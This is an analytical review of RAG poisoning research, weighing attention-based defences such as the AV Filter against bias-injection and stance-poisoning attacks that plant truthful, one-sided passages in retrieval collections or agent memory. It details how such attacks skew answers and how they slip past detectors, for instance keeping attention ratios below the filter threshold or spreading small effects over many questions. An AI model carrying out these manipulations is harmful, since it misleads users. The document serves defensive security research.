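Here $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient. Plain averaging sets every coefficient equal. To learn better coefficients, the researchers hid random sets of tokens in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitted them to the effects of hiding those tokens. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

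AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every answer. Attention therefore contains good evidence of influence in these models, though a plain average can lose it. The AV Filter uses a plain average, which is a reason to expect uneven results between models, and it did do much worse on DeepSeek-R1 than on the others. Still, it may not fail in the same way, since it only has to find one unusual passage among ten rather than rank individual words.

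The AT2 coefficients also worked about as well when learned from a general collection of instructions as from the task itself. This is encouraging for anyone building a filter on them, because the learned weights in AttnDA, the detector for injected instructions, depended heavily on the setting. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test poisoned passages.

Better coefficients may not fix another limitation of attention. A passage can make an answer more or less likely, and attention weights, which are never negative, don't distinguish the two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares how models respond to deleted text, reports that attention was uninformative about this signed effect. A model could attend closely to a false claim while rejecting it, which would fit Ren and colleagues' finding that poisoned documents remained detectable when they didn't change the answer.

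The same paper measured how well two models agree about the effects of deleting text, which matters when a small open model's attention is used to protect a closed model. Agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. If attention behaves similarly, Mistral-7B would be a better guide to which passage influenced GPT-4o than to which word did. That would be a reason to count every token in a passage rather than only the top five.

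Removing text is itself an imperfect test of influence. When a fact appears twice, removing one copy may not change the answer, so a leave-one-out test may credit neither. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which examines this problem in long visual documents, describes a benchmark whose makers masked parts of each page and kept only the questions with a clear source. Among single-page questions, this filter kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once but 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once. Tests built this way therefore include too few of the cases where removal is least reliable.

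Retrieved sets often contain such duplicates, and an attacker can create them. If two planted passages state the same false answer, each might receive 35% of the attention, while removing either one barely changes the answer. Attention would be the better guide in that case. *Cited but Unused* (2026) also found that removing whole passages was a weak test of whether an answer came from the context at all. Passage-level tests had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a test that compared the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the context.

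### Attention sinks and recency

The largest attention weights in a prompt often don't depend on its content. Many heads put most of their attention on one token with little meaning, usually the first in the prompt, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B.

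A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when it has nothing useful to pass on, it can put the weight on a sink. One head in the Gemma 7B model attended sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token was one, and otherwise attended to the first token, which was the sink. The sink's value vector was shorter than those of the other tokens, and attending to it left the head's output almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep model from blending its tokens' vectors until they become too similar.

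A sink can still affect the model without contributing much information. When Barbero and colleagues removed the first token from Gemma's input, a small change elsewhere, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that, in models that process images and text, the sink encodes global information and affects the output.

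The AV Filter's passage score, NPAS, corrects for a sink at the start of the prompt because it counts only attention to the passages. Suppose the first token takes 80% of the answer's attention, the ten passages take 15% and the rest of the prompt takes 5%. A passage with 4.5% of the total has an NPAS of 30% (4.5/15). If the first token took 90% instead and every other share halved, the NPAS would still be 30%. D-SCAN also computes its document shares from the documents alone, which excludes the first token.

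This correction doesn't cover a sink inside a passage. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, notes that a sink is usually the first token but can be anywhere. A sink on a line break in a benign passage, for example, would raise that passage's NPAS for reasons unrelated to the answer. The AV Filter doesn't exclude such tokens, and counting only the top five tokens would keep the sink while discarding most of the passage's other words.

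Recency, the slight advantage of passages near the end of the prompt, is a smaller and more regular distortion. The AV Filter's sorting step reduces it but can't remove it entirely, because some passage still has to come last. If the most attended passages go last, recency increases their existing lead. This would fit the statement by Choudhary and colleagues that sorting both reduces positional bias and amplifies anomalies, but it would also amplify a benign outlier's lead. A defender could instead measure the average score at each position in benign sets and subtract it.

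### Attention as a proxy

Choudhary and colleagues use attention only as a proxy for influence and justify this choice by its results. Attackers who don't know about the attention signal tend to leave traces in it by accident.

This is a reasonable defence of a filter, which can be useful without explaining anything. It also means that the evidence for the filter covers only the attacks and models tested. The 2019 dispute over whether attention is a faithful explanation is no reason to discard those results, but they don't settle it.

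The proxy is much weaker as evidence of a passage's origin. Suppose one question in 100 faces an attack that would succeed without a defence, and the rest have benign retrieved sets. The filter's published rates are about 86% for removing the planted passage and 24% for false alarms. Over 10,000 questions, it would remove about 86 planted passages and also remove passages from roughly 2,350 benign sets. Only about one removal in 28 would involve a planted passage, so a removal would be a poor basis for accusing a document's author.

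### Attackers who know about the signal

Choudhary and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the filter and optimises against it. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time, and 22% on average, over 12 combinations of model, question set and attack method.

Each rate comes from 20 questions, so 35% means seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18% to 57%. The rates are also hard to compare with the main results because the researchers favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked. For example, PoisonedRAG fooled the undefended Mistral model on about 9% of the Natural Questions set, while an adaptive attack succeeded against the filter on 35% of the selected questions.

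The attacks had to be generated separately for each question, which took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours on average, depending on the setting, or roughly a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG. They also required full access to the model and the exact benign passages that the system would retrieve, and few outsiders would have both.

Choudhary and colleagues think the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, but they leave open whether a defender could always find the unusual influence with a realistic amount of computation. The removal studies also show that unusual influence does not always come with unusual attention, so even a fundamental trade-off would not guarantee that this particular filter works.

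*InceptionRAG* reports a 72.3% success rate and a 90.4% bypass rate on Natural Questions against the attention-based defence, compared with at most 16.7% and 51.6% for earlier attacks. This is a more serious result than the 35%, because the attack needs no access to the model's internals and the planted passages were still a minority of the retrieved set. However, earlier attacks also bypassed the filter up to 51.6% of the time, which suggests that it was weaker in this test than in the original experiments, perhaps because the models or settings differed. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether the planted passages drew little attention or whether the filter removed the wrong ones. By contrast, *Eyes-on-Me* (2025), another poisoning attack, deliberately attracts attention to the planted text.

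The adaptive attacks began with passages that stated the attacker's answer, and the hours of computation went into suppressing the resulting attention without losing that answer. Choudhary and colleagues found that reducing this attention in a simple way weakened the attack. An attack that doesn't need concentrated attention would not face this trade-off, so neither the 35% success rate nor the thousandfold increase in computation indicates how hard such an attack would be.

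## Bias injection with truthful, one-sided passages

Response-targeted poisoning plants a specific answer, such as "Tim Cook", but many questions have no single answer to plant. If a user asks whether carbon emissions need stricter rules, an attacker may only want the reply to sound doubtful, and hundreds of different replies could do that. In *bias injection*, the attacker plants truthful, one-sided passages to shift the stance of such replies.

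*Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* (Wu and Saxena, 2025), later retitled *Epistemic Bias Injection*, defines the attack by three properties. The planted passages are more relevant to the question than the benign ones, so the retriever ranks them higher. They all lean the same way, and more strongly than any benign passage. They contain no explicit sign of an attack, such as a falsehood, a command or profanity.

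The conditions on relevance and stance are strict because they compare each planted passage with every benign passage on the question. In a test by Wu and Saxena, just over 74% of the planted passages met both. An attacker who wants to avoid detection also has a reason to limit how one-sided the passages are, because if every planted passage were more extreme than every benign one, a defender could separate them by stance alone.

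In this threat model, the attacker can add passages to the collection but doesn't know which encoder the system uses, which passages the collection already holds, or what the language model's weights are.

### The HPV vaccine example

In Wu and Saxena's example, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The planted passage reports that several parents noticed persistent fatigue in their children after vaccination. This could easily be true, since some teenagers develop fatigue whether or not they are vaccinated. But the passage omits how common such fatigue is among unvaccinated teenagers, and without that comparison the reports are very weak evidence about the vaccine.

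The biased answer says that the vaccine is generally considered safe, but adds that it "has raised concerns among some experts due to potential long-term side effects". The passage, as printed in the example, mentions parents rather than experts, and fatigue rather than long-term effects in general. The answer is therefore less accurate than the passage, which shows that a truthful attack can lead to a misleading claim the attacker never wrote.

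In another example, a user asks whether cryptocurrency is a safe investment in 2025. The attacker plants a passage stating that early investors in Ethereum saw returns of over 400% in 2021. The figure may be right, but the attacker chose a year that makes the investment look good.

### Misinformation, stereotypes and ordinary opinion

Bias injection works by controlling which true claims the model sees, whereas misinformation contains at least one claim that a good fact-checker could show to be false. BadRAG's selective-fact attack also selects true claims, but unlike bias injection, it needs a trigger.

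Poisoning attacks can also aim to produce bias in the common sense of prejudice against a group of people. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRRA, an attack that tries to make a model reproduce stereotypes about gender, race or age. In one example, a user asks who performs well in maths. The unpoisoned system gives a neutral answer, and the poisoned one gives a gendered answer.

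BRRA also assumes a more powerful attacker. Besides planting documents, the attacker manipulates the embedding space so that those documents score higher, and turns the model's biased answers into new documents for the collection. Wu and Saxena consider this much access impractical for an outsider. They also warn that if the attacker alters a passage's embedding directly, turning that embedding back into text could introduce errors.

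Bias injection is hard to distinguish from ordinary advocacy. An industry association might publish an accurate report about the jobs that emissions rules would cost, without intending to influence a language model. An attacker could plant the same report. The two cases differ in who added the report to the collection and why, which the text doesn't record. At best, a defender can establish that the retrieved passages favor one side, and a filter that removed every relevant, one-sided passage would also remove much legitimate argument.

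### The polarization score

Wu and Saxena measure how far a passage leans by computing a *polarization score* (PS) from its embedding. They embed $J$ passages that take different views on one question as $e_1,\dots,e_J$, then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which these vectors differ most.

The spread of the vectors along a direction $u$ of length 1 is the variance $u^\top C u$, where

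$$C=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(e_j-\bar e)(e_j-\bar e)^\top$$

is the covariance matrix and $\bar e$ is the average embedding. To maximise the variance while keeping $u$ at length 1, set the gradient of $u^\top Cu-\lambda(u^\top u-1)$ to zero. This gives $Cu=\lambda u$, so $u$ has to be an eigenvector of $C$, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, known as the first principal component. Wu and Saxena call it the polarization axis, $u_{\text{polar}}$, and score any passage $d$ by projecting its embedding onto it:

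$$\mathrm{PS}(d)=u_{\text{polar}}^\top E(d)$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Two supporting passages are at (0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.1), and two opposing ones are at (−0.4, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.1). The variance is 0.16 for the first number and 0.01 for the second, so the axis is (1, 0). A new passage at (0.2, 0.3) then has a PS of 0.2, which puts it on the supporting side, half as far along the axis as the two supporting passages.

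The method finds the largest difference between the passages, which isn't necessarily their largest disagreement. If the second number reflected writing style and varied between −0.6 and 0.6, the axis would measure style instead of stance. Starting from passages that differ in viewpoint makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Many debates also have more than two sides, and a single axis can capture only one line of disagreement.

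The sign of the score is arbitrary, so "positive" and "negative" only label the two sides. Each question also has its own axis, so a score of 0.1 on vaccines may not mean the same degree of bias as 0.1 on carbon taxes. The main results still average scores over hundreds of questions.

To check the score, Wu and Saxena compared it with stance ratings from GPT-5.2 and found a rank correlation of 0.896, where 1 would mean identical ordering. This is good evidence that the axis usually tracks stance. But both the score and the ratings come from machine learning, so they could share some mistakes. The researchers say the scores also matched their own reading of the passages, but they did no human study. They also did not determine how large a shift is needed to change a reader's mind.

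The size of an attack's effect is the *PS shift*, the absolute difference between the scores of an answer with and without the attack:

$$\Delta\mathrm{PS}=|\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{attacked}})-\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{unattacked}})|$$

### The attack on WIKI-BALANCE

The main experiment uses WIKI-BALANCE, a dataset with 452 open-ended questions on controversial subjects and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages. Wu and Saxena planted 1, 5 or 10 passages for one side of each question, then did the same for the other side. The system retrieved five passages per question, and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers.

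The table shows the results without a defence. The answer shifts are percentages of the average absolute score of unattacked answers, which was 0.060. The numbers in brackets are the same shifts in score units.

| Passages planted | Planted share of retrieved set, negative / positive | Answer shift, negative direction | Answer shift, positive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% / 20% | 67% (0.040) | 92% (0.055) |
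| 5 | 93% / 92% | 125% (0.075) | 203% (0.122) |
| 10 | 98% / 97% | 132% (0.079) | 203% (0.122) |

A single planted passage can fill only one of the five retrieved places, or 20%, and the retriever picked it nearly every time. When five passages were planted, they filled almost the whole retrieved set. In the negative direction, the share of retrieved passages that were both benign and relevant fell from 64% without an attack to 6%. Planting ten made little further difference because there were only five places.

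The planted passages were probably easy to get retrieved. They addressed the question directly, while many of the Wikipedia pages ran to more than 10,000 tokens and covered other topics too. Wu and Saxena also cite earlier research suggesting that retrievers favour text written by language models, as the planted passages were. The ten planted passages roughly matched the average number of benign pages on each question, whereas an attacker on the open web would usually have to compete with more.

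A test on Reddit-Dialogues, a collection of online discussions, gives some idea of how much this matters. The test used ten planted passages, about a fifth of the number of benign ones. Answers shifted by 8% to 38% of the 0.026 baseline. The largest shift was 0.010 in score units, compared with 0.122 on WIKI-BALANCE.

### Large percentages of a small number

The 203% shift is measured against a small baseline, so even a moderate change can look as if the attack had made the answers three times as biased. The baseline is small because unattacked answers mostly stay near the middle, where positive and negative scores are both close to zero.

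Percentage shifts can be misleading when the baseline is small. On HotpotQA, where the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite some of the questions as open-ended ones, the largest shift was 454%, but the baseline was only 0.013, so the answers moved by about 0.059. The 125% shift on WIKI-BALANCE was larger in absolute terms, at 0.075. The HotpotQA baseline also has an uncertainty of 85%, so the percentage could easily have come out much lower or higher.

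The baseline has another problem. The formula for the score, as printed, doesn't subtract the average embedding, so a neutral text may not score zero. This offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so it doesn't affect the shift, but it does affect the average absolute score that the shift is divided by.

Five planted passages moved the average score of the retrieved set by about 0.113 in the negative direction and 0.157 in the positive, and the answers moved 66% and 78% as far, respectively. When nearly everything in the context leaned one way, the model largely followed it, even though its prompt included an instruction to think critically about the passages. The prompt also included an instruction to reach its own conclusion instead of summarising, which may have encouraged it to take a side.

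With one planted passage, the answers shifted by 0.040 and 0.055, more than the retrieved set's shifts of 0.025 and 0.033. A single passage may have had more influence than its one-fifth share of the context would suggest. However, the PS shift counts movement in either direction, so chance differences between two generated answers also add to it. Chance can't explain why the shift grew as the researchers planted more passages, but it may account for part of the smallest figures.

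Wu and Saxena conclude that language models are similarly vulnerable regardless of size. Their data support this when the retrieved set is full of planted passages, where GPT-4.1 shifted by 115% to 201%, much like the smaller models. But with one planted passage, GPT-4.1 shifted by only 36% to 40%, while Llama 3 and the DeepSeek model shifted by 67% to 100%. The three models' baselines are close enough that this is a real difference in the size of the shift. A stronger model may be better at discounting one slanted source among several balanced ones, but it can't weigh evidence that the retriever didn't supply.

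### The fact-checking test

Wu and Saxena ran the planted passages through WikiCheck, an automatic checker based on Wikipedia, to see whether fact-checking would expose them. WikiCheck labels each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. About 68% to 71% of sentences fell into the last group, with little difference between planted and benign passages. Many of these sentences were definitions or descriptions rather than claims, and others depended on details that a general checker doesn't have.

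Of the sentences WikiCheck could judge, it labeled 73% as supported in passages planted for the positive side, 79% in passages planted for the negative side, and only 63% in benign passages. A defender who removed the passages with the most refuted sentences would therefore tend to remove benign ones first.

This is convincing evidence that WikiCheck wouldn't stop the attack, but much weaker evidence that the planted passages were true. WikiCheck refuted 37% of the checkable claims in the benign passages, which came from Wikipedia itself, so it makes many mistakes. Wu and Saxena acknowledge this and point out that a sentence can look false when checked without its context. The planted passages may have scored better just because they contained more general statements that make sense on their own.

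### Stance poisoning with fewer planted passages

In the WIKI-BALANCE tests with five or ten planted passages, those passages made up nearly all of the model's context. Yang and colleagues tested stance poisoning, their version of the attack, in a setting where most of the retrieved text was genuine.

The researchers used 210 controversial questions on 42 topics. The collection held 51,898 documents from the Natural Questions corpus, along with neutral Wikipedia text and genuine arguments for both sides from ProCon, a source of material on public debates. ProCon supplied about 35 documents per topic. The researchers added two to seven documents per topic, all arguing for the same side. At the highest level, planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon material on a topic, but their share of the whole collection was far smaller.

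The evidence that these documents were truthful is better than in the WIKI-BALANCE experiment. Two people examined 252 of the 588 planted documents. After reviewing doubtful cases and settling their disagreements, they found that all 252 were clearly one-sided and that the sources supported every checkable claim. However, the sources were arguments from ProCon, so the check shows that the documents represented real arguments faithfully, not that everything in those arguments was correct.

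Yang and colleagues measured the stance of whole answers rather than a position on an axis. GPT-5-mini labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the stance score is the average of these values. In a check of 50 answers, 90% of its labels matched reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed.

When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, the score was +0.043 without poisoning. It rose to +0.373 when the planted documents supported the proposal and fell to −0.325 when they opposed it. A rise of 0.33 would result if about a third of the answers moved one step, such as from neutral to supporting, or if about a sixth switched from opposing to supporting.

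The effect grew steadily with the number of planted documents, but it was weak at the lowest level. With two planted documents per topic, or 6.4% of the ProCon material, the score was +0.115 for supporting documents and −0.129 for opposing ones. Yang and colleagues note that both confidence intervals exclude zero. But the interval for supporting documents, +0.014 to +0.215, includes the unpoisoned score of +0.043, so planting them may have had no effect at this level.

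The researchers also tested four other models at the highest level. Because models can already have leanings, the gap between a model's scores with the two poisoned collections is a fairer measure of how easily the documents moved it than either score alone.

| Model | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
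| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |

All five models moved in the direction of the attack. Gemma moved least, mainly because the opposing documents had little effect on it. It also had the most refused or blocked answers, which the average excludes.

These shifts happened with far fewer planted passages in the context than in the WIKI-BALANCE attack. Of the five documents the model received, an average of 1.74 were planted when the attacker supported the proposal and 1.42 when the attacker opposed it. The corruption fraction was about 35% and 28%, compared with more than 90% on WIKI-BALANCE when five passages were planted. Both figures were still well above the planted share of the ProCon material, so the retriever seems to have selected planted documents disproportionately often. Document length is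 unlikely to explain this, because the median was 66 words in both groups.

The prompt probably made the attack more effective, because it required the models to answer using only the retrieved documents, to base every claim on them and not to refuse. A model that could draw on its own knowledge might have resisted more. The tests were limited to English, one retriever and planted documents written by a language model. Their results can't be compared directly with the PS shifts, but they show that truthful documents can change the stance of answers without crowding out the other side.

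### One-sided content in an agent's memory

Personal AI agents, which carry out everyday tasks for one user, keep notes between sessions. If a one-sided passage gets into those notes, it can influence answers long after the agent read it.

In *MEMORY Wins All* (ACM Web Conference 2027), Seo, Choi and colleagues studied how social media comments can enter an agent's memory and bias its later recommendations and opinions. Under their full attack, the answers of six smaller models matched the attacker's position 97.9% of the time on average, up from 17.9% without an attack. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 41.8% to 91.0%.

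These high rates don't show how well truthful comments work on their own, because the attack also needs the user to install an add-on that picks out the attacker's comments by a hidden mark in their wording and stores them in a form the agent is likely to use later. Some of the comments are also false, including invented sightings of celebrities. When Seo and colleagues removed the add-on's special features for one model, only 3% to 22% of answers matched the attacker's position, depending on the subject. In three of the four subject areas, this was below the rate with no attack, because the ordinary comments in the feed outweighed the planted ones.

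A smaller test in the same paper is closer to bias injection. Seo and colleagues collected 120 real Reddit discussions and had an agent summarise the comments, store the summary and answer a question on the topic. Without a stored summary, 45% of the answers leaned towards the chosen side. With a summary of all the comments, 55% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent kept only the comments that favoured that side, the figure rose to 73.3%. Nobody had written these comments to influence a language model, so selection alone was enough to shift the answers.

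A model's prior knowledge also affects how easily one-sided passages can bias it. Seo and colleagues stored notes about 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, nearly all of which the model rejected when it had no notes. Notes in favour of a claim led the model to support it 28% of the time. When the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones, so that the model could no longer rely on prior knowledge, support rose to 63%. An attacker would therefore probably have more success biasing answers about an obscure local dispute than about the safety of a well-studied vaccine.

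## Why attention-based detection misses bias injection

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) removes a passage that draws far more of the answer's attention than the others. Wu and Saxena expect it to miss truthful, one-sided passages. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they write that the filter suits attacks with trigger tokens and doesn't apply directly to their attack. In another version, they make the stronger claim that opinion manipulation "introduces no factual errors, syntactic triggers, or anomalous attention patterns".

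A defence designed for one attack can still work on another, so the filter's original purpose doesn't tell us whether it would detect bias injection. The statement about anomalous attention is a prediction, which anyone with an open model could test by planting the passages and measuring the attention weights. Wu and Saxena did not do this, although two of their three language models were open. The defences they tested against their attack rerank passages or check facts, and none uses attention weights.

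They also object that such defences require changes to the model's parameters or to the software that runs it. They are right about the software, because fast inference software often doesn't return attention weights. But the AV Filter doesn't change the parameters, and Choudhary and colleagues protected GPT-4o by reading the attention weights of a separate open model. The inconvenience is a reason not to deploy the filter, but it doesn't affect whether the filter would catch the attack.

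Choudhary and colleagues call their method's effectiveness "unexplored" for attacks that don't aim at a particular answer, such as style manipulation. They don't mention opinion, but bias injection seems to belong in the same group.

### Later tests on opinion attacks

Yang and colleagues studied stance poisoning, which is very close to bias injection. They compared their defence with random selection and with a method that favours varied content, but did not run an attention-based detector. They argue that defences that look for outliers in meaning may miss the planted documents, which are accurate and on topic. TrustRAG, for example, groups documents by meaning and looks for those that deviate from the main groups. GRADA raises the rank of documents that closely resemble many others and lowers the rank of isolated ones. It might even favour a block of planted documents on the same topic,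 though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

*InceptionRAG* did run the AV Filter against a new attack, but the success rates it reports on Natural Questions concern short factual answers.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to bias injection. It shifts opinions without a trigger in the user's question, and Gong and colleagues report that neither general RAG defences nor safeguards for sensitive topics reliably prevented it. They say that existing defences mostly rely on differences between poisoned and clean documents, which leaves room for manipulation through natural language and real facts. However, their attacker has one budget for text that raises a document's rank and another for text meant to influence the model. Either kind of text could leave detectable traces that Wu and Saxena's passages are designed to avoid.

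The claim that attention-based detectors miss bias injection rests on reasoning about how they work, unless someone has tested one on truthful, one-sided passages.

### The AV Filter's four assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions that the AV Filter needs. Bias injection does not affect the one about access to attention weights, because a model computes those weights whatever its passages contain.

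The filter also assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Bias injection breaks this assumption if the retriever picks enough planted passages. In Wu and Saxena's main experiment, the assumption held with one planted passage but failed with five, which filled almost the whole retrieved set. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, planted documents averaged at most 35% of the context, or 1.74 of five documents, so the assumption held on average. However, many questions could still have had three or more planted documents, which would break it.

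Choudhary and colleagues say that no defence can guarantee protection against a poisoned majority without outside knowledge of the truth. If Wu and Saxena had filled the retrieved set with falsehoods instead, the AV Filter would have had the same problem.

Attention-based detection also assumes that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. On an open question, benign passages may disagree even without an attack. If a user asks whether carbon emissions need stricter rules, ten benign passages might include a climate scientist's warning, a manufacturer's complaint and an economist's estimate of the cost, with no shared answer that a planted passage could depart from.

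Truthful passages can support opposite sides of a question without contradicting each other. Some parents may have noticed fatigue after their children's HPV vaccination, while a large trial found no more fatigue in vaccinated teenagers than in others. One of the defences in *InceptionRAG* keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another, so it wouldn't drop either of these for contradicting the other.

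On some questions, though, the assumption of agreement is nearly true. Honest sources on the HPV vaccine would mostly agree that it is safe, and Wu and Saxena's example of an unattacked answer mentions an established safety record over millions of doses. A planted passage would then differ from the majority view. Wu and Saxena think their attack gets harder as factual consensus gets stronger, because there is less accurate material for the other side. If so, the filter's assumption is most accurate on the questions where the attack is hardest.

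Finally, the filter is designed for attackers who want a particular answer and plant words that state or strongly imply it. Bias injection has no single target answer, but the model can still borrow words from a planted passage. In one version of the vaccine example, the attacked answer mentions "persistent fatigue", the symptom in the planted passage. The model may well have attended to that passage while writing those words, but they make up only one clause of the reply, and the rest can draw on other passages.

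### When many passages are planted

Suppose $m$ of ten retrieved passages are planted, and each of them draws $r$ times as much attention as each benign one. A planted passage's Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) is then $100r/(mr+10-m)$. If this is $d$ points above the average of 10, the earlier variance formula for several equal outliers becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{m\,d^2}{10-m}=\frac{100\,m(10-m)(r-1)^2}{\bigl(10+m(r-1)\bigr)^2}$$

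The second form also works when all ten passages are planted. The table gives the variance for several values of $r$ and $m$. The AV Filter's threshold is 26.2.

| Attention to a planted passage, relative to a benign one | 1 planted | 2 planted | 5 planted | 8 planted | 10 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 7 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 times | 25 | 33 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
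| 4 times | 48 | 56 | 36 | 12 | 0 |

If planted passages draw no more attention than benign ones, they add no variance, however many there are. This example leaves out the variance that real retrieved sets have anyway. If each planted passage draws four times as much attention as a benign one, the variance stays above the threshold with up to six planted passages and falls below it with seven. When all ten passages are planted, they determine the whole context, but none draws more attention than the others.

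The formula also implies that each planted passage would have to draw at least about 2.7 times as much attention as a benign one to trigger the filter, however many are planted. Neither Wu and Saxena nor Yang and colleagues report this ratio for their attacks. It could easily be below 2.7, since planted passages that make similar points would compete for the same attention.

Even when a planted passage crosses the threshold, that may not help much either if the filter can remove only one passage in ten. Suppose five of the ten are planted and each draws four times as much attention as a benign one. Together they receive 80% of the attention that goes to the passages. If the filter removes one and the ratio stays the same, the remaining four still receive 76%. A defender could let the filter remove more passages, but it would then also discard more benign ones when it was wrong.

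These figures apply to sets of ten passages. In Wu and Saxena's sets of five, a single planted passage would cross the 26.2 threshold at a ratio of about 1.7, but that threshold was not chosen for sets of that size.

### A single biased passage

The filter is most likely to work when only one passage is biased and the rest are neutral. If Choudhary and colleagues are right that a passage needs unusual influence to override a benign majority, a single passage that changes an answer's stance should also stand out.

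But a planted passage can change an answer's stance without overriding the other passages. Suppose a model averages the positions of its five passages. If four have a polarization score (PS) of 0 and the planted one has a score of 0.2, the answer's score is 0.04. The attacker has moved the answer even though each passage had a fifth of the influence. Factual questions rarely allow this kind of compromise. In the Sagrada Família example, a model that gives "three" a tenth of the weight and "five" the rest will normally answer "five".

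Real models may behave somewhat like this averaging model. Wu and Saxena found that, without an attack, the average score of the answers was close to that of the retrieved passages, and concluded that models usually follow the stance of their context. This result is consistent with averaging, but it doesn't prove that a model averages the passages for each question, because the scores were averaged over hundreds of questions.

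However, one of their results favours the filter. With one planted passage, answers moved 1.6 to 1.7 times as far as the retrieved set did. Taken at face value, this would give the planted passage about a third of the influence instead of a fifth. If its share of attention matched its influence, its NPAS would be 32% to 33%, and the variance across the five passages would be between 36 and 44, well above 26.2.

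This calculation is rough because chance inflates the measured shift, attention can differ from influence, and the threshold comes from sets of ten. A benign passage that got straight to the point might have stood out just as much among long Wikipedia pages. Still, the calculation shows that the claim of "no anomalous attention patterns" is a guess when only one passage is planted.

An attacker can also settle for a small effect on each of many questions. In one example from *DiscourseFlip*, the attacker wants people to believe there is an AI bubble in the stock market. The attack biases answers about Microsoft stock, returns on investment and the dot-com crash, rather than targeting the question of a bubble directly. Gong and colleagues report that 51% of participants in a user study shifted towards the attacker's view, while over 85% either noticed no manipulation or misidentified its target.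 A filter that checks one retrieved set at a time can't add up small effects across questions.

### Long answers and long passages

The AV Filter adds up attention over the whole answer, so the length of the answer matters. Suppose that whenever the model writes a word based on one of ten passages, that passage gets 55% of the attention on passages and the other nine get 5% each. If the answer is a single word taken from the planted passage, that passage has an NPAS of 55% and the variance across the ten passages is 225.

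Now suppose the model writes a 200-word reply, drawing a fifth of it from the planted passage and the rest equally from the other nine. The planted passage's NPAS falls to 15% and the variance to 2.8, even though the model attended to the passage just as strongly while writing the part drawn from it. To cross the threshold, the planted passage would have to supply about 41% of the reply. This example counts attention on every token in a passage, but summing attention over a long answer should have a similar effect on the version that counts only the top few tokens.

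A defender could score each sentence of the answer separately to recover the concentrated attention. But a well-sourced reply will often draw each sentence mainly from one passage, so concentrated attention would be normal. The defender could also lower the threshold, since Choudhary and colleagues set theirs on short answers about recent news, and benign sets for open questions may well have a lower variance. This would work only if planted passages caused more variation than ordinary differences in relevance and detail do.

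The long Wikipedia pages in Wu and Saxena's main dataset cause a different problem. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a page of 12,000 tokens retrieved with four pages of 3,000 would have an NPAS of 50%. The variance would again be 225, even without an attack. A planted passage of a few hundred words would receive very little of the attention. Counting only the top five tokens in each passage, or dividing by length as D-SCAN does, would reduce this effect. Without such a correction, a failed test on this dataset might reflect page length more than stance.

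### Detectors trained on biased passages

D-SCAN and AttnDA learn which attention patterns to look for. Researchers could train a similar detector on bias injection, and the argument so far does not rule out that it would find signals a simple variance measure misses. For instance, some attention heads may respond to emotive wording or to a claim repeated in several passages.

A high score would be hard to interpret, though. Wu and Saxena, as well as Yang and colleagues, used a language model to write the planted passages, but took much of the benign material from Wikipedia and other existing sources. A detector could therefore do well by recognising machine-written prose. Such a detector would miss an attacker who copied a one-sided newspaper article, and would flag honest authors who write with a language model's help.

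Wu and Saxena prompt a model for passages that share a stance but differ in evidence, framing and style, and keep only those whose polarization scores are close to a target. By design, the passages have little in common beyond the question and the side they take, so a detector has few other features to learn.

To find out what a trained detector has learned, researchers would need a control group of one-sided passages that nobody planted, matched to the planted ones in length, style and relevance. If the detector removed both kinds equally often, it would be detecting one-sidedness, which may still be useful but is a different task from detecting planted passages.

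### Removing the only dissenting passage

The AV Filter can also remove passages needed to answer the question. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that if very few benign passages contain the correct answer, those passages may attract a lot of attention and the filter may discard them. They add that no one can resolve an even split between correct and planted evidence without outside knowledge.

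Their false-alarm tests suggest that models often attend heavily to one benign passage. On Natural Questions, even with the threshold raised to 40, the filter removed a passage from 24% of benign sets for Llama 2 and 27% for Mistral.

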